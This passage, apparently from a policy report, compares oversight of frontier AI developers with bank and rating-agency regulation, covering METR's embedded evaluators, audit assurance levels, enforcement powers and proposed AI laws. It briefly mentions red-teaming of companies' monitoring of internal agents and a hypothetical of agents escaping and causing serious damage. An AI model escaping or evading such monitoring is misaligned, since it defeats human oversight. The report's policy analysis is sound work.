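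METR's lack of legal standing looks like the most important objection, though Gyges treats it as the least important. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, and both sides know this when they disagree. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and this influenced the design of its pilot assessment, which, for example, offered participants a "silent exit option". If a company can leave an assessment without anyone announcing it, readers can't tell whether the companies with the worst results left.

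So far METR hasn't behaved like a captured examiner. It called Anthropic's case on misalignment far from adequate, and in March one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR published the result and says the employee found several new vulnerabilities. Its independence will face a harder test when it finds something that would delay an important release.

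### Rating agencies and other checkers chosen by the checked

In finance, companies already choose and pay some of the people who check them. Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

Moody's started charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie could study the effect by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

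The stakes grew when banks began packaging mortgages into securities. A bank could ask several agencies how they would rate a package, then pay for the ratings it liked. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated ones. John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang studied complex securities built from such loans and found that a leading agency often gave top ratings to a larger share of a deal than its own model supported. The deals with the most generous adjustments to the model's results were later downgraded more severely.

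Fees were one cause, but the agencies also had little data on what would happen if house prices fell nationwide, so an honest analyst could have made the same mistake. But an agency that turned cautious would have lost business to its rivals immediately, while the consequences of being too generous took years to appear.

METR avoids half of this problem by refusing cash, but Anthropic still selected it. Another evaluator that wants access to a frontier developer might notice which kinds of reports lead to an invitation.

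Accenture is closer to the rating agencies. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture in December, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude so they could help clients adopt it. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but its consultants would find it awkward to sell Claude to a bank while its evaluators were calling Claude unsafe.

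The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had this conflict at the energy company Enron, where in 2000 it earned $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would make Accenture choose between its two roles at Anthropic.

A stricter remedy is to stop companies choosing their own evaluators. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit, and their factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed selection, payment and rechecking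 together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign rating agencies to some securities, but the final law only ordered a study. Assigning evaluators to AI developers is easier because there are fewer companies to cover, but competent evaluators are also scarcer. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

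### The right to publish

Unlike bank examiners, METR can publish its conclusions while the company is still in business and the problem is still fixable. An examiner who published a finding would lose their job and might face prosecution. Making conclusions public also helps limit capture, because outsiders can see when an evaluator is too lenient.

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how useful this right is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with its researchers between 12 August and 29 October. Most of that period came before Anthropic announced the embedded team, so the assessment is better evidence for deep access than for stationing evaluators inside the company. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

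METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and judged that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a point no one could have raised from the public report alone.

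METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is uncertain. In the main analysis, a score that combines many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The team wasn't unanimous, and it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

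The cause of the speed-up is also uncertain. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, and hiring and other changes would account for the rest. Staff who answered informal polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was sensible to treat this as very loose evidence, because an experiment set up in an hour may still wait days for a training run or produce nothing useful.

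With a threshold of two, much depends on judgement, and Anthropic's redactions prevented readers from forming their own. METR had kept the right to say when redactions affected its findings, and used it to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa reports that METR conceded readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended Anthropic's reasons for them.

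McCandlish has a point, since publishing a method for faster AI research would undermine the slowdown that Amodei wants. But Anthropic alone decides which details qualify. A judge or regulator could decide instead, as in the European procedure for disputed credit scores. Some proposals for supervising AI would deny the supervisor access to training methods because they are sensitive, but METR could hardly have estimated the pace of progress without information about training.

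Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks people expect too much of verification at this stage. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that developers' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company makes claims covering every important question about losing control of AI. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other developers could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators were.

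Secrecy does more damage in AI evaluation than in banking, because evaluators often have to invent a measurement before they can use it. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Her approach will be hardest to follow for the most informative evidence about a company's pace of progress, because competitors would most like to read that evidence.

### Whether employees can speak freely

Outside testing has already led to at least one fix. After researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found gaps in how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, the company extended the monitoring to more of its training and testing. The evaluators had no power to order this, but OpenAI had agreed to the test, and the fix didn't require it to give up a product.

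Evaluators also need employees to tell them things that nobody has written down, and recent dismissals at OpenAI may discourage this. On 9 October the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety, the Associated Press reported. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

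Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company is entitled to punish someone for mishandling secrets, but it would give the same explanation if it were punishing candour. For an evaluator, what the three did matters less than what their former colleagues now believe. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to say will probably say less, and the evaluator won't know what they left out.

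By law, a bank can't punish an employee for telling a federal banking agency about a suspected violation. California protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but that protection doesn't clearly cover talking to a private evaluator.

Developers could fix much of this themselves. They could adopt a written rule that lets any employee discuss any safety matter privately with the embedded team and makes the evaluators, who have signed confidentiality agreements, responsible for protecting secrets. They could also agree to tell the evaluators before disciplining anyone over such a conversation. If a developer refused both, there would be some reason to doubt its promise of employee-like access.

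### Four levels of assurance

A company can advertise either two weeks of testing or years of investigation as an "audit". In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* so that readers could tell the difference. The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is, so a thorough audit could conclude that a developer is dangerous.

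At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and accept a fair amount of what the company tells them without checking it, much as the better outside evaluations already do. At level 2, they look further into the company's practices and get more non-public information. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. By level 3, auditors should depend much less on what the company chooses to show them. Level 4 requires continuous checks that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors. Rival governments would want something like that before they relied on an AI treaty.

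METR's team at Anthropic has access that would suit level 2 or higher. But employee-like access isn't enough for level 4, because a company can also deceive its employees, most of whom see only the projects they work on.

To catch a deliberate deception, auditors need records the company can't easily rewrite. For example, a developer might give them a list of all its large training runs. They could add up the computation used for those runs and for serving customers, then compare the total with what the company's data centres could have supplied. If the total came to only 70% of that capacity, they would ask about the other 30%, which could well have an innocent explanation, such as idle chips or failed runs. Trading firms similarly check their own records against the exchange's.

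### Risks that build up across developers

Even a perfect audit of one developer can miss a danger that several create together. Before 2008, many banks held top-rated mortgage securities, and each bank's holdings looked safe. When the ratings proved wrong, the banks all needed to sell at once, and prices fell further. Regulators now also watch the financial system as a whole, an approach called macroprudential supervision.

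A report on a single AI company would not show the combined risk across companies. Suppose five developers each face a 1% chance in a given year that their internal agents will escape and do serious damage, and each calls that risk low. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such escape is about 5%. If all five use the same flawed monitoring software, the chance of any escape could be nearer 1%, but agents from all five companies might then escape together.

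Competition can add to the risk. An evaluator might learn that a developer has cut its testing from six weeks to three because a rival is about to release a model. The evaluator wouldn't know that the rival had cut its own testing for the same reason.

Someone who watched every developer could ask each the same questions: how long they test, which monitoring tools they share, how much of their research AI does, and what went wrong last quarter. The answers would need common definitions to be comparable. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods already make their results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. She added that a weaker model may outperform a stronger one if the software around it is better. A table of models' test scores could therefore rank the developers' actual systems in the wrong order.

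METR is the obvious candidate for now, because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But it has to keep each company's secrets from the other, and either could stop working with it. A government body could require the same figures from every developer and publish only the totals, though with so few developers, a company might still work out a competitor's figures.

The example from finance is only mildly encouraging. In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US regulators and can place a large non-bank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The council did this to four companies. One won its release in court, and the council had released the other three by the end of 2018.

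## Making findings binding

METR can call Anthropic's case on misalignment inadequate, but Anthropic decides what to do about it. A bank has less choice, because the agency that criticises it can then issue an order, impose a fine or take steps to close it. Few findings lead to such action, but the possibility is part of the reason banks fix many of the problems found.

### From a request to the loss of a licence

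Lawyers often describe a regulator's powers as a ladder, from an informal warning to the loss of a licence. US bank regulators roughly follow this order, though they can skip steps if a problem is serious enough.

| Step | Who decides | How the firm can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal request | The examiner | Decline |
| Supervisory finding | The examination team and its managers | Appeal within the agency |
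| Private agreement | Agency officials and the bank's board, who both sign it | Refuse to sign and risk a public order |
| Public order | The agency's leaders | A hearing, then a federal appeals court |
| Penalty | The agency's leaders, or a judge if the agency sues | The same, or a defence in court |
| Growth limit | The agency's leaders, as a term of an order | The same as for other orders |
| Removal of a manager | The agency's leaders | The manager gets a hearing and can appeal |
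| Loss of licence | The authority that granted the charter; the FDIC can separately end deposit insurance | A court challenge, sometimes after the bank has closed |

The first three steps are usually confidential, and an agency generally can't ask a court to enforce them. A public order is binding. If the bank violates it, the agency can fine the bank for the violation alone or ask a federal court to enforce the order.

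A bank that contests an order gets a hearing before an administrative judge, who recommends a decision to the agency's leaders. The agency that brings the case therefore also decides it, subject to review by an appeals court. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC can't use such hearings to fine people for fraud, because defendants in those cases have a right to a jury. Firms have since tried the same argument against other regulators. Most firms sign a consent order instead, usually without admitting anything, since a case can last years and a bank may need the same agency's approval for its next merger.

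When waiting would be dangerous, a bank regulator can issue a temporary order immediately, and the bank has ten days to ask a court to block it.

The agency can ban a manager from banking only if it shows misconduct, some resulting harm or gain, and either dishonesty or disregard for the bank's safety. John Stumpf resigned as chief executive of Wells Fargo in October 2016, after the public learned that employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. He accepted a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million fine more than three years later.

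A giant bank has little reason to fear the final sanction, closure, because closing a bank with tens of millions of customers would hurt those customers more than most misconduct does. The CFPB can't close a bank anyway, because it doesn't grant charters.

### Hello Digit and Wells Fargo's automated errors

Hello Digit sold an app that saved money for people who had trouble saving on their own. For $5 a month, its algorithm analyzed a customer's checking account, calculated how much she could spare and moved that amount. The company said it "never transfers more than you can afford" and promised to reimburse any overdraft fees.

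According to the CFPB, the app routinely caused overdrafts, and customers complained about them daily. The company had received nearly 70,000 requests for reimbursement since 2017 and often refused them. It also kept much of the interest on customers' savings after saying it wouldn't. In August 2022 the bureau ordered it to pay the claims it had wrongly denied and fined it $2.7 million. The order required at least $68,145 in redress, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB enters into consent order with fintech company* (2022).

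The bureau built its case on Hello Digit's broken promises, which was probably the easiest way to win. But the company could stop deceiving people either by improving the algorithm or by dropping the guarantee. If it dropped the guarantee, new customers would know what they were getting, and the app could still overdraw their accounts.

The CFPB's December 2022 order against Wells Fargo dealt with much larger failures. The bank had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as possible fraud, and customers lost access to their money for an average of at least two weeks. It had also misapplied car loan payments, wrongfully repossessed cars, and for years improperly refused to modify mortgages for thousands of struggling borrowers. Wells Fargo had disclosed in 2018 that a calculation error in its software caused it to refuse about 870 of these borrowers,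 and that about 545 of them lost their homes.

The bank had to pay more than $2 billion to customers and a $1.7 billion penalty. It said it had already done much of the repair work the order required. The order therefore did more to compensate people than to stop the errors. Some customers had waited a decade for that compensation, and a refund was a poor remedy for those who had gone through foreclosure.

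### Are the penalties big enough?

If a firm gains $10 million by leaving a fault alone and has a one in four chance of getting caught, it has a financial reason to fix the fault only when it expects to pay more than $40 million if caught. Regulators seldom publish how much the firm gained, so outsiders usually have to guess from the harm to customers.

Suppose Wells Fargo gained $2 billion from ignoring the faults, the amount it later returned. It paid $3.7 billion in all, so ignoring them would have been profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 54%. The $2 billion probably overstates the gain, because the bank earned little from freezing someone's account. The calculation also leaves out the damage to the bank's reputation. Still, the $1.7 billion penalty, the largest the CFPB had ever imposed, equaled only about seven weeks of the bank's 2022 profits.

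Hello Digit's fine was about 40 times the minimum redress, a ratio that may overstate its severity. The redress covered only refused claims, and the bureau gave no figure for the interest the company kept. The fine equalled one year's subscription fees from 45,000 customers. The lender Oportun had bought the company for a little over $200 million eight months before the fine.

Unlike Knight Capital, Wells Fargo left its customers to pay for many of its mistakes, so more of its incentive to prevent them had to come from the penalty.

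### Seven years under the asset cap

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and controls. National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo sheds asset cap, ending seven years of handcuffs* describes the measure as novel at the time. The action also required the bank to replace three board members, according to Independent Banker's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

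A fine ends when the bank pays it, but the cap cost the bank more every year that its rivals grew, and the bank could end it only by satisfying the Federal Reserve. The Fed could credibly threaten to keep the cap in place because customers could still use their accounts.

Wells Fargo initially expected the cap on its growth to end in the first half of 2019. The Federal Reserve's board voted unanimously to lift it on 30 May 2025, according to RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). By then the bank had improved its risk management and completed an outside review of the improvements, according to the Federal Reserve's *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction* (2025). The rest of the 2018 order ended in March 2026, after a second outside review. The Federal Reserve (2026) says the repairs "spanned nearly a decade".

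By a rough calculation, the cap may have cost Wells Fargo about $8 billion a year in profit by the end of 2024, nearly five times the 2022 penalty. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, Bank of America's assets grew by 43%, while Wells Fargo's shrank slightly. The estimate assumes that without the cap, Wells Fargo would have grown as fast as Bank of America and earned 1% a year on the extra assets. The true cost could be much lower, since Wells Fargo might not have found good uses for another $840 billion.

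The cap also hurt customers. When the pandemic began, Wells Fargo said the cap restricted its emergency lending to small businesses, and the Federal Reserve relaxed it for those loans in April 2020.

I think the cap is the best example in finance of a remedy that stayed in force until the bank changed. It is less clear that the cap made the bank change quickly. The OCC fined the bank another $250 million in 2021, more than three years into the cap, for failing to repair its mortgage business. The bank also replaced its chief executive twice after the scandal and was under more than a dozen regulatory orders at one point, so nobody can isolate the cap's effect.

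The end of the cap also coincided with a change of government. National Mortgage News reports that progress had seemed slow until "a switch seemed to flip in January" 2025, and the bank shed seven enforcement actions in five months. Two orders lifted that February dated from 2011. Some of this may reflect a friendlier administration. But the board voted unanimously to end the cap while it still included governors appointed by the previous president, and repairs that had taken years could plausibly have finished around the same time.

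### Courts could fund the CFPB but couldn't make it examine anyone

Congress tried to protect the CFPB from political pressure by letting it draw money from the Federal Reserve instead of asking lawmakers each year. The bureau's requests had reached $729 million by fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026). But the bureau's director makes those requests, so the arrangement doesn't protect its funding if the director doesn't want the money.

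The bureau received no funding in the third quarter of fiscal 2025 or the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Fed transfers funds to CFPB for agency operations* (2026). The administration argued that the Federal Reserve could fund the bureau only out of profits, and that the Fed had none. Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB’s Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction* describes a court's rejection of this reading of the law. By September, three judges had ruled against the attempt to halt funding, according to Berry's *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (2026).

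In July 2026 the bureau asked for $51.7 million for the quarter. In its letter, CFPB (2026), the bureau says it chose the figure to comply with a court order and could do its job with "a significantly smaller budget". Congress had cut the most the bureau could request for fiscal 2025 from $823 million to $446 million.

In 2025 the CFPB planned to cut about 88% of its workforce, including 90% of the supervision division, according to PYMNTS. An appeals court blocked mass firings in June 2026 (Berry 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). The next month, the bureau and its union agreed to hold off on layoffs until the Senate confirmed a director (Berry 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). The nominee, Brian Johnson, cleared a Senate committee in September on a party-line vote (Williams 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate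 Banking*). A newer plan would cut 67% of the workforce.

So judges kept much of the bureau's staff employed but didn't decide what the staff worked on. In January the bureau expected to do fewer than 70 examinations in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB to Slash Examinations, Switch to All-Virtual Reviews* (2026). Credit union association GoWest's *CFPB to Relaunch Supervision in 2026 With Exams Going Fully Virtual* compares this with more than 600 "supervisory events" in a typical earlier year. Those events may include more than full examinations, so the drop could be smaller than it looks.

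The bureau says it wants to avoid duplicating the states' work. But the GAO found that the bureau had also stopped taking part in multistate examinations, and that it planned to leave firms to states with "ample authority" without saying which states or firms. A lender in a state with few examiners may now have no active supervisor, and neither its customers nor Congress can easily find out whether it has one.

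### What governments can do to a developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which investigated the Apple Card. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but the final law dropped that ban.

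These states can penalize a developer but lack the steps that normally lead to a penalty. They have no examiners inside developers to discover that a company broke its own framework, so they depend on the company's reports, whistleblowers and the press. The fines are small for a large developer, since one with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. SB 53 also has the weakness of the Hello Digit order, because it mostly holds a company to its own promises, which the company can weaken.

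The European Commission has more of these enforcement powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, though EU judges can cancel or change the fine. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but it might not do that to a model that millions of Europeans use at work, for the same reason that regulators rarely close giant banks.

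*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. It also describes approval before release as the administration's current approach, though Congress hasn't passed a law establishing it. Without such a law, the approach has little formal force, but a company that needs the government's goodwill would find it hard to refuse.

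Congress has three serious proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Measure | Status | What it adds | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Reports and published frameworks | Penalty |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Similar duties and a state oversight office | Penalty |
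| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce | Document requests, testing and orders to reduce risk | Withdrawal of a model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent verifiers, but no binding federal safety standards | Blocking a model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verifiers and approval before every advanced release | Refusal of a licence for a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside developers, binding standards and liability for harm to third parties | Blocking a model, plus limits on growth |

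Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals. It would let the regulator make companies set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. This power is the closest any of the three comes to Wells Fargo's asset cap.

The cap on the bank's assets was easy to check because accountants already measured them. Nobody can measure AI capabilities as well. Even METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up varied widely with the assumptions. A regulator could more easily limit training compute, but a developer that found a more efficient method could still make faster progress within the limit.

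Time matters more for AI developers than it did for Wells Fargo. A developer that made no progress for seven years would not survive, so even a six-month limit would give it a strong reason to fix a problem. Yet most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't start for 18 months. The exception is the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders, which would begin almost immediately.

All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. An earlier Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws in exchange for a federal power to block models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, legal researcher Bullock (2026) opposed that trade in the Great American AI Act, the draft from which FRONTIER grew. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its override of state laws would make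 it do more harm than good. The CFPB's last two years support his caution, because Massachusetts could still act against Earnest when the federal bureau retreated.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an approval requirement for models binds only as far as the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with releases. It therefore matters what happens when the agency doesn't answer. A president who dislikes AI companies can stop them by leaving the office empty if silence means no, and one who likes them can approve everything the same way if silence means yes.

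### Licensing private verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a way to depend less on government staff. The government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators that could show their methods achieved them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that fell short.

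These private regulators could pay higher salaries than any government agency and change their methods without waiting for a new law. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts adopt part of this idea by relying on independent verification organisations. The head of Fathom, a group that promotes such verifiers, praised the original FRONTIER Act in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

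Those outcomes are hard to judge by when the harm may never have happened. If the harm were a car crash, the government could count crashes and drop the verifier whose clients had too many. When there is nothing to count, a lenient verifier has the same record as a strict one, and is cheaper and more pleasant to deal with. Credit rating agencies had this problem with mortgage securities before 2008, even though they had decades of ordinary defaults to learn from.

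The market would also be tiny, with about five frontier developers and three verifiers. Losing one client could ruin a verifier, and revoking one verifier's licence could leave two developers with nobody to approve their models. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that at this scale, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent.

As a compromise, the government could assign licensed verifiers to developers, pay them from a levy on the industry and recheck some of their work, much as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Verifiers would still bring their expertise but wouldn't have to please the developer to keep the job, and only the government could stop a model.

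### Cost, incumbents and arbitrary officials

The technology trade group NetChoice objected to the Great American AI Act, which would have fined developers $1 million per violation. It says audits and data-sharing could put companies' trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The worry is reasonable, since a verifier who works for two rivals is an attractive target for spies. A company that spends billions on training can bear the direct cost of complying more easily than a small one can.

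One complaint is that strict rules protect established companies, because smaller rivals can't afford the lawyers they need to get a licence. Revenue thresholds help, and SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act set its revenue threshold at $50 million, which would have covered much smaller companies.

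Large companies can also benefit from weak rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could have forestalled stronger regulation. If so, it would have helped Anthropic without keeping competitors out of the market. Lawmakers should probably worry less about whether an incumbent supports a bill than about what powers the bill would give officials over that company.

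The objection about discretion is the hardest to answer. Victoria Dorfman, the CFPB's general counsel, accuses its previous leadership of "indefensibly harassing regulated businesses with impunity". FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026) contrasts this accusation with a report by the bureau's inspector general, who found that enforcement under former director Rohit Chopra was at or below earlier monthly averages. House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Leads First Democratic Hearing Since November’s Landslide Victory* (2026), a partisan summary, reports that the inspector general also found the bureau had followed its procedures. These findings are evidence against a general campaign of harassment, but an agency can bring an ordinary number of cases, follow every procedure and still treat one company unfairly.

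An official who can block a model could use the power to punish a company for criticising the president or to help its competitor, and the risk is greater when there are only a handful of developers. Congress could require written reasons for every refusal, set a deadline for decisions and make an emergency halt expire after a few weeks unless a judge extends it. Judges would need expert help and access to secret evidence, but they already handle both in other kinds of cases.

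Officials can also be arbitrary by doing nothing, and a company has no reason to appeal when they do. Congress limits officials' discretion over banks by requiring regular on-site safety examinations. A law on frontier models could set a minimum schedule of examinations and require the regulator to publish how many it completed.
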